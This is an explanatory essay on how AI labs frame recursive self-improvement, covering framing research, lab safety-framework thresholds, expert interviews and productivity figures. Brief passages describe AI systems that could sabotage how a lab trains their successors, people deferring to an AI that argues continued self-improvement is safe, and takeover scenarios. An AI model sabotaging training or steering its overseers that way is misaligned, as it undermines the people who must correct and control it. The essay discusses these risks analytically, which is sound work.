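# How AI labs describe self-improving AI, and what the public and policymakers take from it

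## Recursive self-improvement and framing effects in brief

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) means AI systems designing and building better successors, which do the same in turn. In June 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published *When AI builds itself*, an essay on how far its own work had moved toward RSI. "We are not there yet," the company wrote, adding that RSI was "not inevitable" but "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for." Axios instead opened its report, *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors*, by saying that AI development was moving so fast that "soon it will be able to advance itself without human involvement."

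The two are closer than they look side by side. Axios kept "could" and "help" in its headline, and the striking phrase came from Anthropic, whose scenario Axios quoted further down: each new Claude "could be built by the version before it, without human involvement." But Axios's opening line dropped the "could" and the "if" that introduced the scenario. Those words mark it as something that might happen rather than something on its way, and it isn't obvious how much readers or lawmakers notice them. Working that out takes some knowledge of how labs build AI models and what psychologists have learned about wording.

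*Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) traces the idea of recursive self-improvement at least to the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines" and so set off an "intelligence explosion." The idea stayed theoretical for over half a century, until AI systems became good enough at programming and research to take over parts of AI development. Labs then began applying the term "recursive self-improvement" to their own work, though they use it for different degrees of automation.

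### How labs build a model, and what AI now does

A modern AI model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. Its behavior comes from training rather than from rules written by hand. Engineers write code that feeds the model text and other data, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers until the model predicts that data well. Further rounds of training reward it for completing tasks. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026), published in Fortune, quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, describing modern AI as "grown more than designed."

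Much of the labor in AI development goes into finding out how to train a better model. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI describes a series of steps in which researchers think of an improvement, write tests to judge whether a model has gotten better, build the software to try the idea at scale, catch bugs and unsafe behavior during training, and add the ideas that work to the main training run. A failure at any step can hold up all the others. OpenAI sorts this work into six categories borrowed from the research group Epoch AI: decide, design, build, run, analyze, and communicate. Anthropic divides it more coarsely into engineering (writing code, setting up the infrastructure, overseeing training) and research (choosing experiments, interpreting the results, picking what to try next).

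AI now does much of the work of building and running AI models. As of May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. OpenAI reports in *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) that its staff used early versions of that model to debug its own training, manage its own deployment and diagnose its test results. People stayed in charge of all this work.

Claude can also do much of the work in a research project once someone has set it up. In April 2026 Anthropic asked a group of Claude agents (models that work through many steps with little supervision) to work on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about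 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but humans had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

Conitzer tried a small version of recursive self-improvement as an ordinary user by asking an AI system to train as large a language model as it could from scratch. The system did so after one high-level prompt, and when he asked for improvements, it tried and evaluated several. The resulting model was not very good, as expected given how little computing power an ordinary user gets. The exercise mostly shows that AI can carry out many of the necessary steps in a row. It is harder to establish whether AI can produce a successor better than itself.

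People still contribute most by deciding what to do. Anthropic tested this by collecting 129 moments when one of its researchers had steered a work session off course, showing various Claude models only the work up to that point, and asking for a next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged the answers. It preferred the suggestion of Claude Mythos Preview, the best performer, to the human's actual choice 64% of the time. A footnote reports that the models won only about 20% of the time on another 127 moments, where the human's next move was already strong, so the 64% figure does not show superhuman judgment. At OpenAI, very little of what the agents write is high-level planning, and people still set priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system.

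### The claims from October 2025 to September 2026

In a livestream in October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "plausible" that the company would have "an intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, as Engadget recalled in *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*. On November 6, OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) described current systems as "more like 80% of the way to an AI researcher than 20%." On February 5, 2026, OpenAI introduced GPT‑5.3‑Codex as its first model "instrumental in creating itself." By May 8 the idea had reached general news briefings, and Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) told subscribers that labs were close to automating their research cycle. On June 2, OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier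 AI* (2026), a policy paper for a US federal framework, reported "early signs" of recursive self-improvement (RSI), by which it meant AI speeding up AI development. Within days, Anthropic said "not there yet" about a much more demanding version of the same term. On September 6, OpenAI announced that it had reached the intern goal, defining an intern as "a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction." In the same post, it said that it did not yet know "how to safely get all the way to aligned, full RSI."

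### Two kinds of framing

Framing something means choosing how to word it and what to stress. A framing effect is a change in people's judgment caused by this choice rather than by new facts. But researchers use "framing" for two rather different things, and evidence for one doesn't automatically support the other.

Equivalence framing puts the same facts in different words. Brugman's *Equivalence and emphasis frames* gives the example of "two-thirds wins" against "one-third loses." The classic demonstration is in Tversky and Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). University students answering short questionnaires in classrooms imagined a disease that would probably kill 600 people and chose between two programs against it. In the first version, one program would save 200 people for certain, while the other offered a one-in-three chance of saving all 600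 and a two-in-three chance of saving no one. Of 152 students, 72% chose the certain rescue.

A second group of 155 students read the same story, but with the programs described by how many people would die. Under one program, 400 people would die for certain. Under the other, there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that 600 would. Only 22% chose the certain option, and 78% gambled. The programs were the same as before, since saving 200 of 600 people means that 400 die. In both versions, the gamble also has the same expected result as the certain option, because a one-in-three chance of saving 600 people saves 200 on average.

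Tversky and Kahneman explain the reversal with prospect theory, their account of how people make risky choices. People judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and each additional life saved matters a little less than the one before. Saving 200 people therefore feels more than a third as good as saving 600, so the certain rescue looks better than the gamble. Each additional death also matters a little less, so 400 deaths feel more than two-thirds as bad as 600, and a gamble that might prevent them all becomes attractive. People also underweight moderate probabilities, which strengthens both preferences.

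Later studies have found the same effect, though smaller than in 1981. *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* puts it at about 0.60 standard deviations, and cites a nearly identical figure from a survey of more than 100,000 people in 49 countries. In one replication in *Online panels in social science research*, 73.7% of workers on the Mechanical Turk platform chose the sure option when they read about lives saved, and 41.0% when they read about deaths. The gap was about 33 percentage points, compared with 50 in the original study.

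As in the framing experiments, two accurate descriptions of the same facts about AI can probably lead people to different choices. The size of the effect doesn't carry over, because someone reading about recursive self-improvement isn't choosing between two gambles with exact odds. Still, some sentences in lab reports could be replaced with equivalent ones that have a different emphasis. OpenAI wrote that over half of its agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. It could have written, with equal accuracy, that agents finished some of those tasks, though fewer than half, without human intervention.

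Emphasis framing makes *different* facts prominent. All of them may be true, but the versions no longer contain the same information. *Effects of News Frames on Perceived Risk, Emotions, and Learning* draws this distinction for news coverage. In the older, standard account, *Framing*, Entman (1993) says framing is essentially "selection and salience", in which a writer picks some aspects of a situation and makes them more noticeable, meaningful or memorable. In doing so the writer may define a problem, point to its cause, pass moral judgment or recommend a remedy. What the writer leaves out can matter just as much. Entman cites survey work from the AIDS epidemic, in which a majority backed the rights of people with AIDS when the question stressed civil liberties, and a majority backed mandatory testing when it stressed public health.

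Most framing of automated AI research is of this second type. OpenAI's September post gives a figure for how much its agents work and also states that people still set the research priorities. A journalist could write an accurate story about either, but the two stories would leave quite different impressions. Because such stories report different facts, emphasis effects are harder to interpret than the disease problem. Someone who reads only about the busy agents and becomes more worried has not obviously made a mistake, since they are responding to the facts they were given. Entman's own article separates the two types less clearly, using the disease problem as its main example of selection. Entman adds a warning that applies to any study of AI coverage: finding a frame in a text does not guarantee that it influenced anyone, because what stands out to readers depends partly on what they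 already believe.

### Hedges, caveats and exaggeration

A hedge is a word or phrase that weakens the claim it appears in. In Anthropic's phrase "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for," the hedge is "could." Replacing it with "will" would turn a statement of possibility into a prediction.

A caveat states what the evidence cannot show, but because it is separate from the figure it qualifies, anyone can quote the figure accurately and omit the caveat. In an essay, Anthropic reports that its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It also warns that lines of code measure quantity over quality, so the figure is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain." Anthropic itself comes close to separating the two, since the essay's introduction features an eightfold increase and the warning appears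 only much later.

A report exaggerates when it makes a stronger claim than the document it describes. OpenAI wrote that, for each day of work by its human researchers, its research arm was using "3.1 agent-workdays of effort." Kahn opened his article by saying that the agents produce "more than three days of research output" for each day that the human researchers work. This changes a claim about effort into one about output, which needs more evidence because an agent can run for eight hours and achieve very little. As eWeek explained in *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, the number measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. Kahn quotes OpenAI's original sentence a few paragraphs later, so readers who get that far can spot the difference.

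The comparison here is with the source document, not the truth. Even if OpenAI's agents do produce three days' worth of research per human day, the opening line would still exaggerate what OpenAI wrote. Conversely, if a lab overstates its own data and a newspaper reports the claim accurately, comparing the two texts would not reveal the problem.

### The path of a claim

OpenAI calculated the 3.1 figure by adding up its agents' running time, converting it to eight-hour workdays and comparing it with human labor. The lab's text described the result as "agent-workdays of effort" and added qualifications, including that the overall pace of research probably won't keep up with such metrics. The claim then reached the news and its readers, who may remember only that AI triples something. Finally, a legislator or aide who reads the claim has to decide whether it calls for a law. The meaning can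 shift each time the figure is passed on, including when the lab first puts its measurement into words, before any journalist is involved.

Labs can also address the public directly. Altman gave his research-intern timetable on a livestream, where Pachocki joined him and said that the automated researcher was "not to be confused with a human who researches AI," according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*. In September Pachocki wrote in an essay on OpenAI's site that the company does not prioritize improving its models at mathematics research specifically, because it feels urgency about RSI and automated safety research. Direct communication keeps the lab's hedges intact, but it also means that no outsider adjusts the lab's choice of emphasis.

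Interviews fall in between, since the lab picks the words and the reporter picks which ones to print. Noam Brown, a senior OpenAI researcher, told The Information that he would choose the company's GPT‑5.6 model over a human research intern for most tasks, a more vivid claim than anything in OpenAI's formal definition of an intern. Anthropic's Jack Clark, who wrote the June essay with Marina Favaro, told Axios that the best approach was to "socialize the concept and basically give people a sense of what's coming." He wanted lawmakers to join that conversation before they began hearing about recursive self-improvement in earnest from other sources.

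## What labs and experts mean by recursive self-improvement

Clark wanted to "socialize the concept" of recursive self-improvement (RSI), but labs use the term to mean different things. They may mean that AI speeds up their research, does most of it, or could build the next model on its own. Someone who hears only that a lab is making "progress toward RSI" can't tell which of these the lab is claiming.

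### Five degrees of automation

Anthropic explains its progress by comparing Claude with an employee who gains experience. A new engineer gets a specific task, such as fixing a broken export button. Later the engineer gets only a goal, such as finding out why a network slows down under heavy load, and has to work out the method. The most senior staff decide which problems deserve any work at all. Dividing this progression a little more finely, and extending it to the point where people drop out, gives a scale with five steps:

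1. AI writes code. People decide what the code should do, and they review it.
2. AI runs experiments that people specify. In a test that Anthropic repeats with each new model, Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make it run faster while still passing fixed correctness checks.
3. AI proposes experiments. People choose the problem and the measure of success, but AI decides what to try, as Claude agents did in Anthropic's project on weak supervisors.
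4. AI sets directions. It decides which problems matter, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach.
5. AI builds its successor unaided.

The scale is a simplification because its steps overlap. An AI system can design good experiments for a problem with a clear score and still get stuck on a messier one, so a lab starts one step before finishing the previous one. Strictly speaking, even building a successor unaided is recursive only if the successor can also build a better model.

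Anthropic defines RSI at the far end of the range, as a system "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor," and says that "large performance gaps" remain in Claude's ability to choose goals. *When AI builds itself* sketches three possible futures. Progress could stall, AI could do most of the development while people set directions and judge results, or AI could begin building its own successors. Anthropic thinks its evidence points to the second. It calls the third, which the essay is titled after, plausible, but doesn't present it as the likeliest result of the trends it measured. Even under full RSI, Anthropic expects people to keep checking and overseeing the work, so "autonomously" refers to who builds the model and doesn't rule out supervision.

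OpenAI's "research intern" would have much less autonomy, running experiments that people specify. The definition covers well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Longer tasks don't necessarily require more autonomy, because a system can work on a problem for days while someone else makes every important choice about it.

The "automated AI researcher" that OpenAI hopes to have by March 2028 is harder to place. OpenAI says it would "work under human supervision" to advance AI and make it safer, but doesn't specify who would choose the research questions. Fortune (2026) describes a system that could set its own questions and run experiments with less human input or supervision. If Fortune's description is right, the system would set research directions. If human supervision includes choosing the problems, the system would only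 propose experiments, which Anthropic's agents have already done on one problem.

OpenAI doesn't define "aligned, full RSI" in its September post either. "Full" presumably means the far end of the scale. "Aligned" adds a condition about safety, which *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) describes as getting AI to "try to do the right thing" by human standards. The post also mentions "rapid RSI," which adds a claim about speed. These properties are separate, and the abbreviation alone doesn't imply any of them. The software developer Willison (2026) noticed that OpenAI hadn't spelled out the abbreviation, and guessed that RSI was the company's "new AGI" (artificial general intelligence, another term with many definitions). On his blog, Willison explains RSI as "when AI systems help train their successors." That description is loose enough to include GPT‑5.3‑Codex, which helped debug its own training.

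Pachocki's usage also differs from Anthropic's definition in allowing people to take part in RSI. He expects AI systems to "increasingly drive their own development," but he wants people to "remain part of the self-improvement loop." Under Anthropic's definition, a process would not count as RSI if people still had to do some of the designing. The two companies could therefore agree on every fact about a lab in 2028 and still disagree about whether it had achieved RSI.

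### What the safety frameworks would trigger

Definitions matter more in the labs' safety frameworks, which describe the capabilities the labs would consider dangerous and how they would respond. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds for AI self-improvement, and OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May 2026 that the framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

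A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold when its effect is like giving every researcher a "highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant," compared with how they worked in 2024. Stronger security is the only safeguard OpenAI lists specifically for this level. OpenAI defines the intern by the tasks it can do and the High threshold by how much a model helps researchers, so "mid-career" doesn't mean that the threshold is more advanced than the intern. The September post doesn't relate the intern to either threshold.

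OpenAI's "Critical" threshold is for a model "capable of recursively self improving (i.e., fully automated AI R&D)." Either of two signs is enough to meet it. The first is a superhuman research-scientist agent. The second is a model that produces a generational improvement, like the one from OpenAI's o1 model to its o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example of the shorter time. If a model reaches the threshold, OpenAI will halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet its Critical standard.

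The speed test doesn't quite match the definition. If research went five times faster while people still chose every direction, OpenAI would have to treat the model as recursively self-improving even though it hadn't fully automated anything. OpenAI's June policy paper also uses the term differently from the definition. The paper reported "early signs" of RSI, by which OpenAI meant that AI was speeding up development. A reader who knew the term only from the framework could reasonably think OpenAI was seeing early signs of a capability that would oblige it to stop.

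The online essay *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that the speed test would trigger too late, after about three years' worth of progress had accumulated. That depends on how long "several months" is, which OpenAI doesn't specify. At five times the 2024 pace, three months would bring 15 months' worth of progress, and it would take a little over seven months to reach three years' worth. The essay's more basic objection is that nobody can measure the threshold as written. It also points out that self-improvement was the only tracked risk in the safety documentation for GPT‑5.5 that no outside evaluator had examined. The superhuman-researcher sign could trigger a halt sooner, but the threshold includes no test for it.

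Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, sets a threshold for automated research in fields where fast progress could threaten international security. For now the company evaluates only AI research. It would consider the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. It would also consider the threshold met if AI capabilities began to improve at double the usual rate, automation was plausibly a large part of the reason, and the trend seemed likely to bring further acceleration. The usual rate means both the rate Anthropic would otherwise expect and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without much help from AI.

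Doubling the rate of AI progress is a bigger change than it sounds because progress compounds. In Anthropic's example, a year of ordinary progress triples both computing power and algorithmic efficiency, which together increase effective scale ninefold. A year at double the rate would match two ordinary years, bringing an 81-fold increase (9 × 9) rather than an 18-fold one. Anthropic distinguishes this from doubling researchers' productivity, since twice the input doesn't necessarily give twice the progress. An earlier version of the definition referred to compressing two years of progress into one, which readers found unclear. Anthropic (2026) rewrote it in April to make clear that it doesn't mean doubling productivity.

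Faster progress alone could be enough to cross Anthropic's threshold for automated research, as at OpenAI. In the future Anthropic thinks most likely, AI does most of the work while people still set directions, and AI capabilities might improve twice as fast. If so, Anthropic would have crossed its threshold without having recursive self-improvement as its own essay uses the term.

Crossing this threshold would not automatically stop development. Anthropic plans to log all critical AI-development activity and use AI to search the logs for security threats and worrying behavior by people or AI systems. It also plans systematic checks of Claude's behavior and published risk reports, with at least one outside reviewer. Some of these preparations have begun, including what the company calls "moonshot" research projects on security. It recommends much more for the industry as a whole, such as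 protection against attackers backed by leading states and controls that would stop even a lab's chief executive from misusing its models, but says it can't commit to those measures unilaterally.

According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's original policy committed it to pausing if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next capability level. Anthropic now says it remains free to pause, and it has made some further commitments that depend on its competitors doing the same.

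Anthropic used to have a lower threshold, for AI that could fully automate entry-level AI research. On February 10, 2026, it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but said that ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgment than it would like. Two weeks later, the company rewrote the whole policy. The July version has no threshold for entry-level AI research, though Anthropic says that adding an earlier one may be sensible. The policy has a separate threshold for AI systems that people rely on heavily and that could carry out sabotage, for example by manipulating how a lab trains their successors. Such sabotage could become a problem well before AI can build a successor unaided.

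Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers similar ground under the name "machine learning research and development." It sets "critical capability levels" at which a model's research abilities could, if a lab managed them badly, reduce society's ability to manage AI risks in general. Google DeepMind can keep developing a model that reaches one of these levels if the company judges that the model is secure enough against theft. Before releasing the model, or using it internally in high-risk ways, the company must also judge that its safeguards have reduced the risk of severe harm to an acceptable level. In April 2026 the company added a lower, "tracked" level for risks that might appear sooner. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, counts this as an improvement but criticizes the framework for relying on internal judgment with limited external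 accountability.

The same advance could therefore lead to different responses depending on where it happened. If automation tripled the pace of AI progress for a year, Anthropic would probably have crossed its threshold, which requires only a doubling. OpenAI, the company that has tied its threshold to a halt, would fall short of its fivefold speed test. The response would also depend on how each lab measured its own pace. Google DeepMind says it may use its own progress in speeding up research as evidence, because outsiders are unlikely to put much more effort into this than it does.

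### Disagreements about the word

Some arguments about RSI are mainly about terminology. In *No need to panic about Anthropic's new blog*, the cognitive scientist Marcus called Anthropic's essay "a bait and switch" to some degree. In his view, the company raised the fear of humans losing control of AI but had shown only faster coding, "entirely under human control." He treats RSI, as the essay's results illustrate it, as a useful coding tool that already exists, and says that AGI, which he defines as a machine that can do anything a human can do autonomously, is harder and does not exist.

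Marcus and Anthropic mostly agree about the facts. Marcus says that RSI has arrived because he is talking about the bottom of the scale, while Anthropic is talking about the top and says that it hasn't. He has a point about the essay's presentation, since its title and warnings concern AI that builds itself, but most of its evidence concerns coding and well-specified experiments. However, "just faster coding" leaves out the agents that designed their own experiments, although people had set the problem.

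The gap between RSI and AGI also may not be reassuring. Pachocki argues that AI can become very useful or very dangerous once it matches enough human abilities, even if it doesn't match all of them. For example, an AI system that was excellent at AI research but very bad at raising children would not be AGI by Marcus's definition, yet it might still be able to build a better version of itself.

At an October 2026 event held by FAR.AI, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, organizers asked Conitzer's working group to list the conditions under which it would make sense to go ahead with RSI. The group soon found that it had to settle what RSI was. One question was whether it counts as RSI if people still do some of the steps but AI makes the whole process much faster. Conitzer thinks AI already seems to be speeding up the process in this way.

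Another question was whether it counts as recursive self-improvement if AI does all the work and people only approve each step. People would formally remain in control, but Conitzer worries that they would lose track of what was happening and let it continue because the AI argued that doing so was safe. He compares them to a judge who has to decide on bail after opaque software has labeled the defendant high-risk. If judges already tend to defer to fairly simple software in a familiar setting, people will find it much harder to overrule a superhuman AI on the design of its successor. A phrase like OpenAI's "under human supervision" is therefore less informative than it looks, because it could describe either a scientist who directs every project or a manager who approves work that no one at the lab understands.

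### Disagreements about what will happen

Better definitions would still leave open how far and how fast automation will go, and with what results. The most detailed evidence on what researchers expect comes from Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. They invited 182 researchers and interviewed the 25 who agreed, for 40 to 60 minutes each, in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies and four had previously. Nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry, and two worked at nonprofits.

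Twenty of the 25 researchers named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The most common reason was that it would amplify all the others. One participant called it "a superset worry." Many also feared that regulators, institutions and human understanding would fall behind. But to avoid steering people toward a particular scenario, the interviewers had used a broad definition, covering any AI system that could "meaningfully contribute" to developing leading models. Today's coding agents might qualify under that definition, so the figure of 20 doesn't show how much automation the researchers had in mind.

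Only two participants clearly rejected the idea that AI could recursively improve itself. Seventeen described much the same path, in which AI gets good at programming, becomes more independent and eventually does research. They disagreed about how hard the last step would be. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to it through gradual improvements, while academics more often expected major obstacles. Fifteen participants distinguished coming up with research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected the ideas to be harder for AI. Two of them thought AI would produce ideas easily enough but have trouble telling the good ones from the bad. One researcher at a leading company objected to the "all or nothing view" that self-improvement would start one day when somebody got it working, and thought the change would be much more gradual.

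The split between companies and universities has several possible explanations. People inside the labs have watched AI improve firsthand and have seen earlier doubts turn out to be wrong. But strong believers are also more likely to join a lab, and some participants pointed out that companies with investors have reasons to exaggerate. Academics face pressures too. One said that anyone who raised the subject at a university risked "being derided for being a bit of a crackpot." The interviews can't show which group is better calibrated.

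The interviews also can't show what AI researchers in general believe. Fewer than one in seven of those invited took part. Field and colleagues found many of them through papers and workshops on self-improving AI or through personal contacts, so people who think about the subject a lot were more likely to be in the sample. Field alone developed the categories for analyzing the transcripts, and Claude sorted participants' positions for the study's charts. The interviews took place before the lab announcements of 2026, which may have changed some views.

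The participants were divided on whether governments or labs should set red lines for automated research. A forecasting researcher said that the more concrete a red line is, "the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger it is supposed to track. That doubt applies to Anthropic's doubling test and OpenAI's fivefold test, which are meant to make a vague danger concrete but could both be met by a lab where people still direct the research. Almost all participants favored transparency measures, such as mandatory reporting on how much AI research a lab has automated, and five clearly preferred them to fixed thresholds.

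Later reactions to Anthropic's essay show the same division over forecasts. *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, quotes Arun Rao, who teaches at UCLA, as expecting "a longer journey than Anthropic expects." Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, points to shortages of data and computing power. The computer scientist Newport is more dismissive and calls RSI a "trope" that lets people discuss science fiction without engaging with technical details. His more substantial objection is that scaling up language models won't be nearly enough.

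Marcus likewise thinks that AGI will require new ideas rather than better-optimized code. Anthropic answers a version of this objection in its essay, saying that field-changing ideas arrive years apart and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude already does well. It adds that even if Claude never learned to choose good problems, each researcher could direct far more work than before. But Anthropic also concedes that good research judgment may not come from more data and computing, in which case progress could stall until someone found a new approach. It considers this unlikely because none of the trends it measures has yet flattened. So Anthropic and its critics can describe the same obstacle and still disagree about how likely it is to stop progress.

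Conitzer thinks the more serious gap is the lack of a clear framework for thinking about what RSI would lead to. RSI might stall and leave somewhat better AI. If it took off, it might produce a much stronger version of today's AI, which would easily hack systems and prove theorems but stay mostly in the digital world. It might instead produce AI that runs factories and robots but still reasons in ways people can follow. Or AI might come to understand the world in ways people can't grasp, and asking them for feedback would be like asking a dog whether its owner should move to Japan or Turkey. Conitzer doesn't know how anyone would argue that one of these outcomes is more likely than another.

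He thinks this explains why his working group proposed such different conditions for going ahead. Some members wanted to fix weaknesses in cybersecurity first, which makes sense if RSI leads to better hackers. Others wanted assurance that the AI wouldn't take over much of the universe by sending out space probes. Anthropic expects milder effects. It argues that bottlenecks would still set the pace of daily life even with full RSI because more intelligence can't, for example, reveal what a drug does over decades of use.

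Conitzer uses a simple game to show how much depends on the forecast. Two labs each decide whether to start RSI. Starting brings a benefit of 1 to the lab that does it and an expected harm of *r* to both labs. If the harms add up, each lab gets 1 − 2*r* when both start and 0 when neither does. A lab that starts alone gets 1 − *r* and leaves the other with −*r*. Starting therefore changes a lab's own result by 1 − *r*, whatever the other lab does. If *r* is below ½, each lab has a reason to start, and both end up better off than if neither had started. If *r* is between ½ and 1, each still has a reason to start, but both end up worse off than if neither had started, which makes the game a Prisoner's Dilemma. If *r* is above 1, neither has a reason to start.

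The game changes if a second RSI process adds no harm beyond that of the first. If *r* is 1.5, a lab does better to hold back if the other lab holds back (a payoff of 0 rather than −0.5), and to start if the other has already started (−0.5 rather than −1.5). Conitzer thinks this is closer to the argument people sometimes make for starting RSI, that somebody else will do it anyway. In this game, two labs that could rely on each other to hold back would both want to. Which game the labs are playing depends on how dangerous RSI is, and Conitzer doesn't think anyone understands the risks well enough to call it safe.

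## What the labs' productivity figures measure

How soon RSI might arrive depends partly on how much AI already speeds up AI research. Outsiders can't observe this directly, so most of the public evidence is figures that Anthropic published in June 2026 and OpenAI published in September. Both companies included caveats, though some are much easier to find than others.

| Figure | What the lab counted | Where the main caveat appears |
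|---|---|---|
| Claude writes over 80% of merged code (Anthropic) | Lines of production code that Anthropic can attribute to Claude | Footnote |
| 8 times as much code per engineer (Anthropic) | Lines merged per engineer per day | Main text, long after the figure first appears |
| 4 times the output (Anthropic) | The median guess of 130 research staff | Next sentence, with reasons in a footnote |
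| 52-fold speedup (Anthropic) | The running speed of one small training program | Footnote |
| Better next step 64% of the time (Anthropic) | A Claude judge's verdicts on 129 moments when a researcher went off course | Main text, but the 20% result for other moments is only in a footnote |
| 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday (OpenAI) | Agents' running time, in eight-hour units | Introduction and appendix |
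| Over $600 a day for the median researcher (OpenAI) | Use of AI models, at the prices customers pay | Same sentence, with the definition of "researcher" in the appendix |
| People intervened in over half of successful 4–8-hour tasks (OpenAI) | Tasks that an AI classifier rated as successes | Notes to the charts |

### How much of the code Claude writes

Anthropic's 80% figure is the share of lines merged into its production code that it can attribute to Claude. Every line counts equally, whether it repairs a training run or adds a routine test. The figure excludes the time people spend telling Claude what to write and checking the result. In the footnote, Anthropic calls the figure conservative because its tracking misses some of Claude's lines and because the remainder includes auto-generated code that no human wrote either. The company's leaders have given a figure of 90% or more, which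 also counts scripts and experimental code.

In March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. About seven months later, he said in an interview that this was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, but added that it held on many teams and not uniformly. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, concluded in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* that the claim was false for the company as a whole. It estimated that Claude wrote about 50% of merged lines across the company and 90% on a minority of teams. The company-wide share would be closer to 90% if it included all useful code, such as scripts that someone runs once.

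Redwood's 50% is an informal estimate based on private conversations with Anthropic staff and Amodei's public remarks. It is consistent with Anthropic's later figure of 80%, because the two measure different things at different times. The 80% covers only merged code, a narrower measure, and describes May 2026, by which time Claude had had several more months to take over more of the coding.

Redwood Research guessed that a 90% share of AI-written code would mean less than a twofold gain in engineers' productivity, rather than the tenfold gain it seems to imply, because AI makes it easy to produce code of very low value. Suppose an engineer still writes 1,000 lines a week by hand, and Claude adds 9,000 lines of scripts and charts that nobody would have had time for before. Claude's share is 90%, but the engineer's original work takes as long as ever. One reader of the analysis objected that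 developers at good companies are responsible for the quality of what they merge, so such a small gain would mean that quality had dropped a long way. But the extra scripts and charts could be well written and still add little value.

Anthropic reports that in April 2026 Claude shipped over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. The fixes were useful, but they didn't save Anthropic four years of labor, since the company presents them as work that wouldn't otherwise have happened.

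The essay also gives the eightfold figure two different baselines. The introduction compares today's output with the period from 2021 to 2025, while the body compares it with 2024. Output per engineer was flat until 2024 and began to climb in 2025, so the two baselines can't be quite the same. If engineers merged twice as much code in 2025 as in each earlier year, the five-year average would be 20% above the 2024 level. This difference is small next to an eightfold rise, and Anthropic's own warning that line counts overstate productivity matters more.

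Research on other programmers supports the warning. *Where is the acceleration of science?* (2026), an economics blog post, discusses estimates by Demirer, Musolff and Yang that AI increased the number of lines of code more than tenfold but had a far smaller effect on the number of software releases.

In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed a measure that doesn't depend on lines of code. It tracks how much of the company's research and development AI performs, weighting each task by how long it would take a person. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), Claude led 26% of this work in August, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad prompt while people supervised. The ratings come partly from Claude itself, but the result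 is useful alongside the 80% figure because it shows that an AI system can write most of a company's code while leading about a quarter of its research and development.

### Staff estimates of their own speed

For the fourfold figure, Anthropic asked employees in March 2026 how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview compared with having no AI. The question covered only the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, which sensibly excludes the extra scripts and charts. But respondents had to guess how fast they would be without tools they used every day. Anthropic expects the true gain was "somewhat lower," and cites evidence in a footnote from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, that developers can overestimate such gains.

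METR's evidence comes from a randomized trial in early 2025. As Willison describes it, 16 experienced developers worked on tasks from their own open-source projects, and METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. In a later survey report, METR (2026) says the developers overestimated how much time AI saved them by 40 percentage points on average, which means they thought it had saved them about a fifth of their time.

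The 19% slowdown is now out of date. METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part before. METR (2026) reported in February that the returning developers took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new recruits took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both estimates are compatible with no effect.

METR considers these results unreliable and probably too low. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, even for $50 an hour, so some of the most enthusiastic users stayed out of the trial. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back tasks that they didn't want to risk doing without AI. One reported avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. Others worked on something unrelated while an agent ran, and then struggled to say how long the original task had taken. METR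 thinks AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data very weak evidence for the size of the increase.

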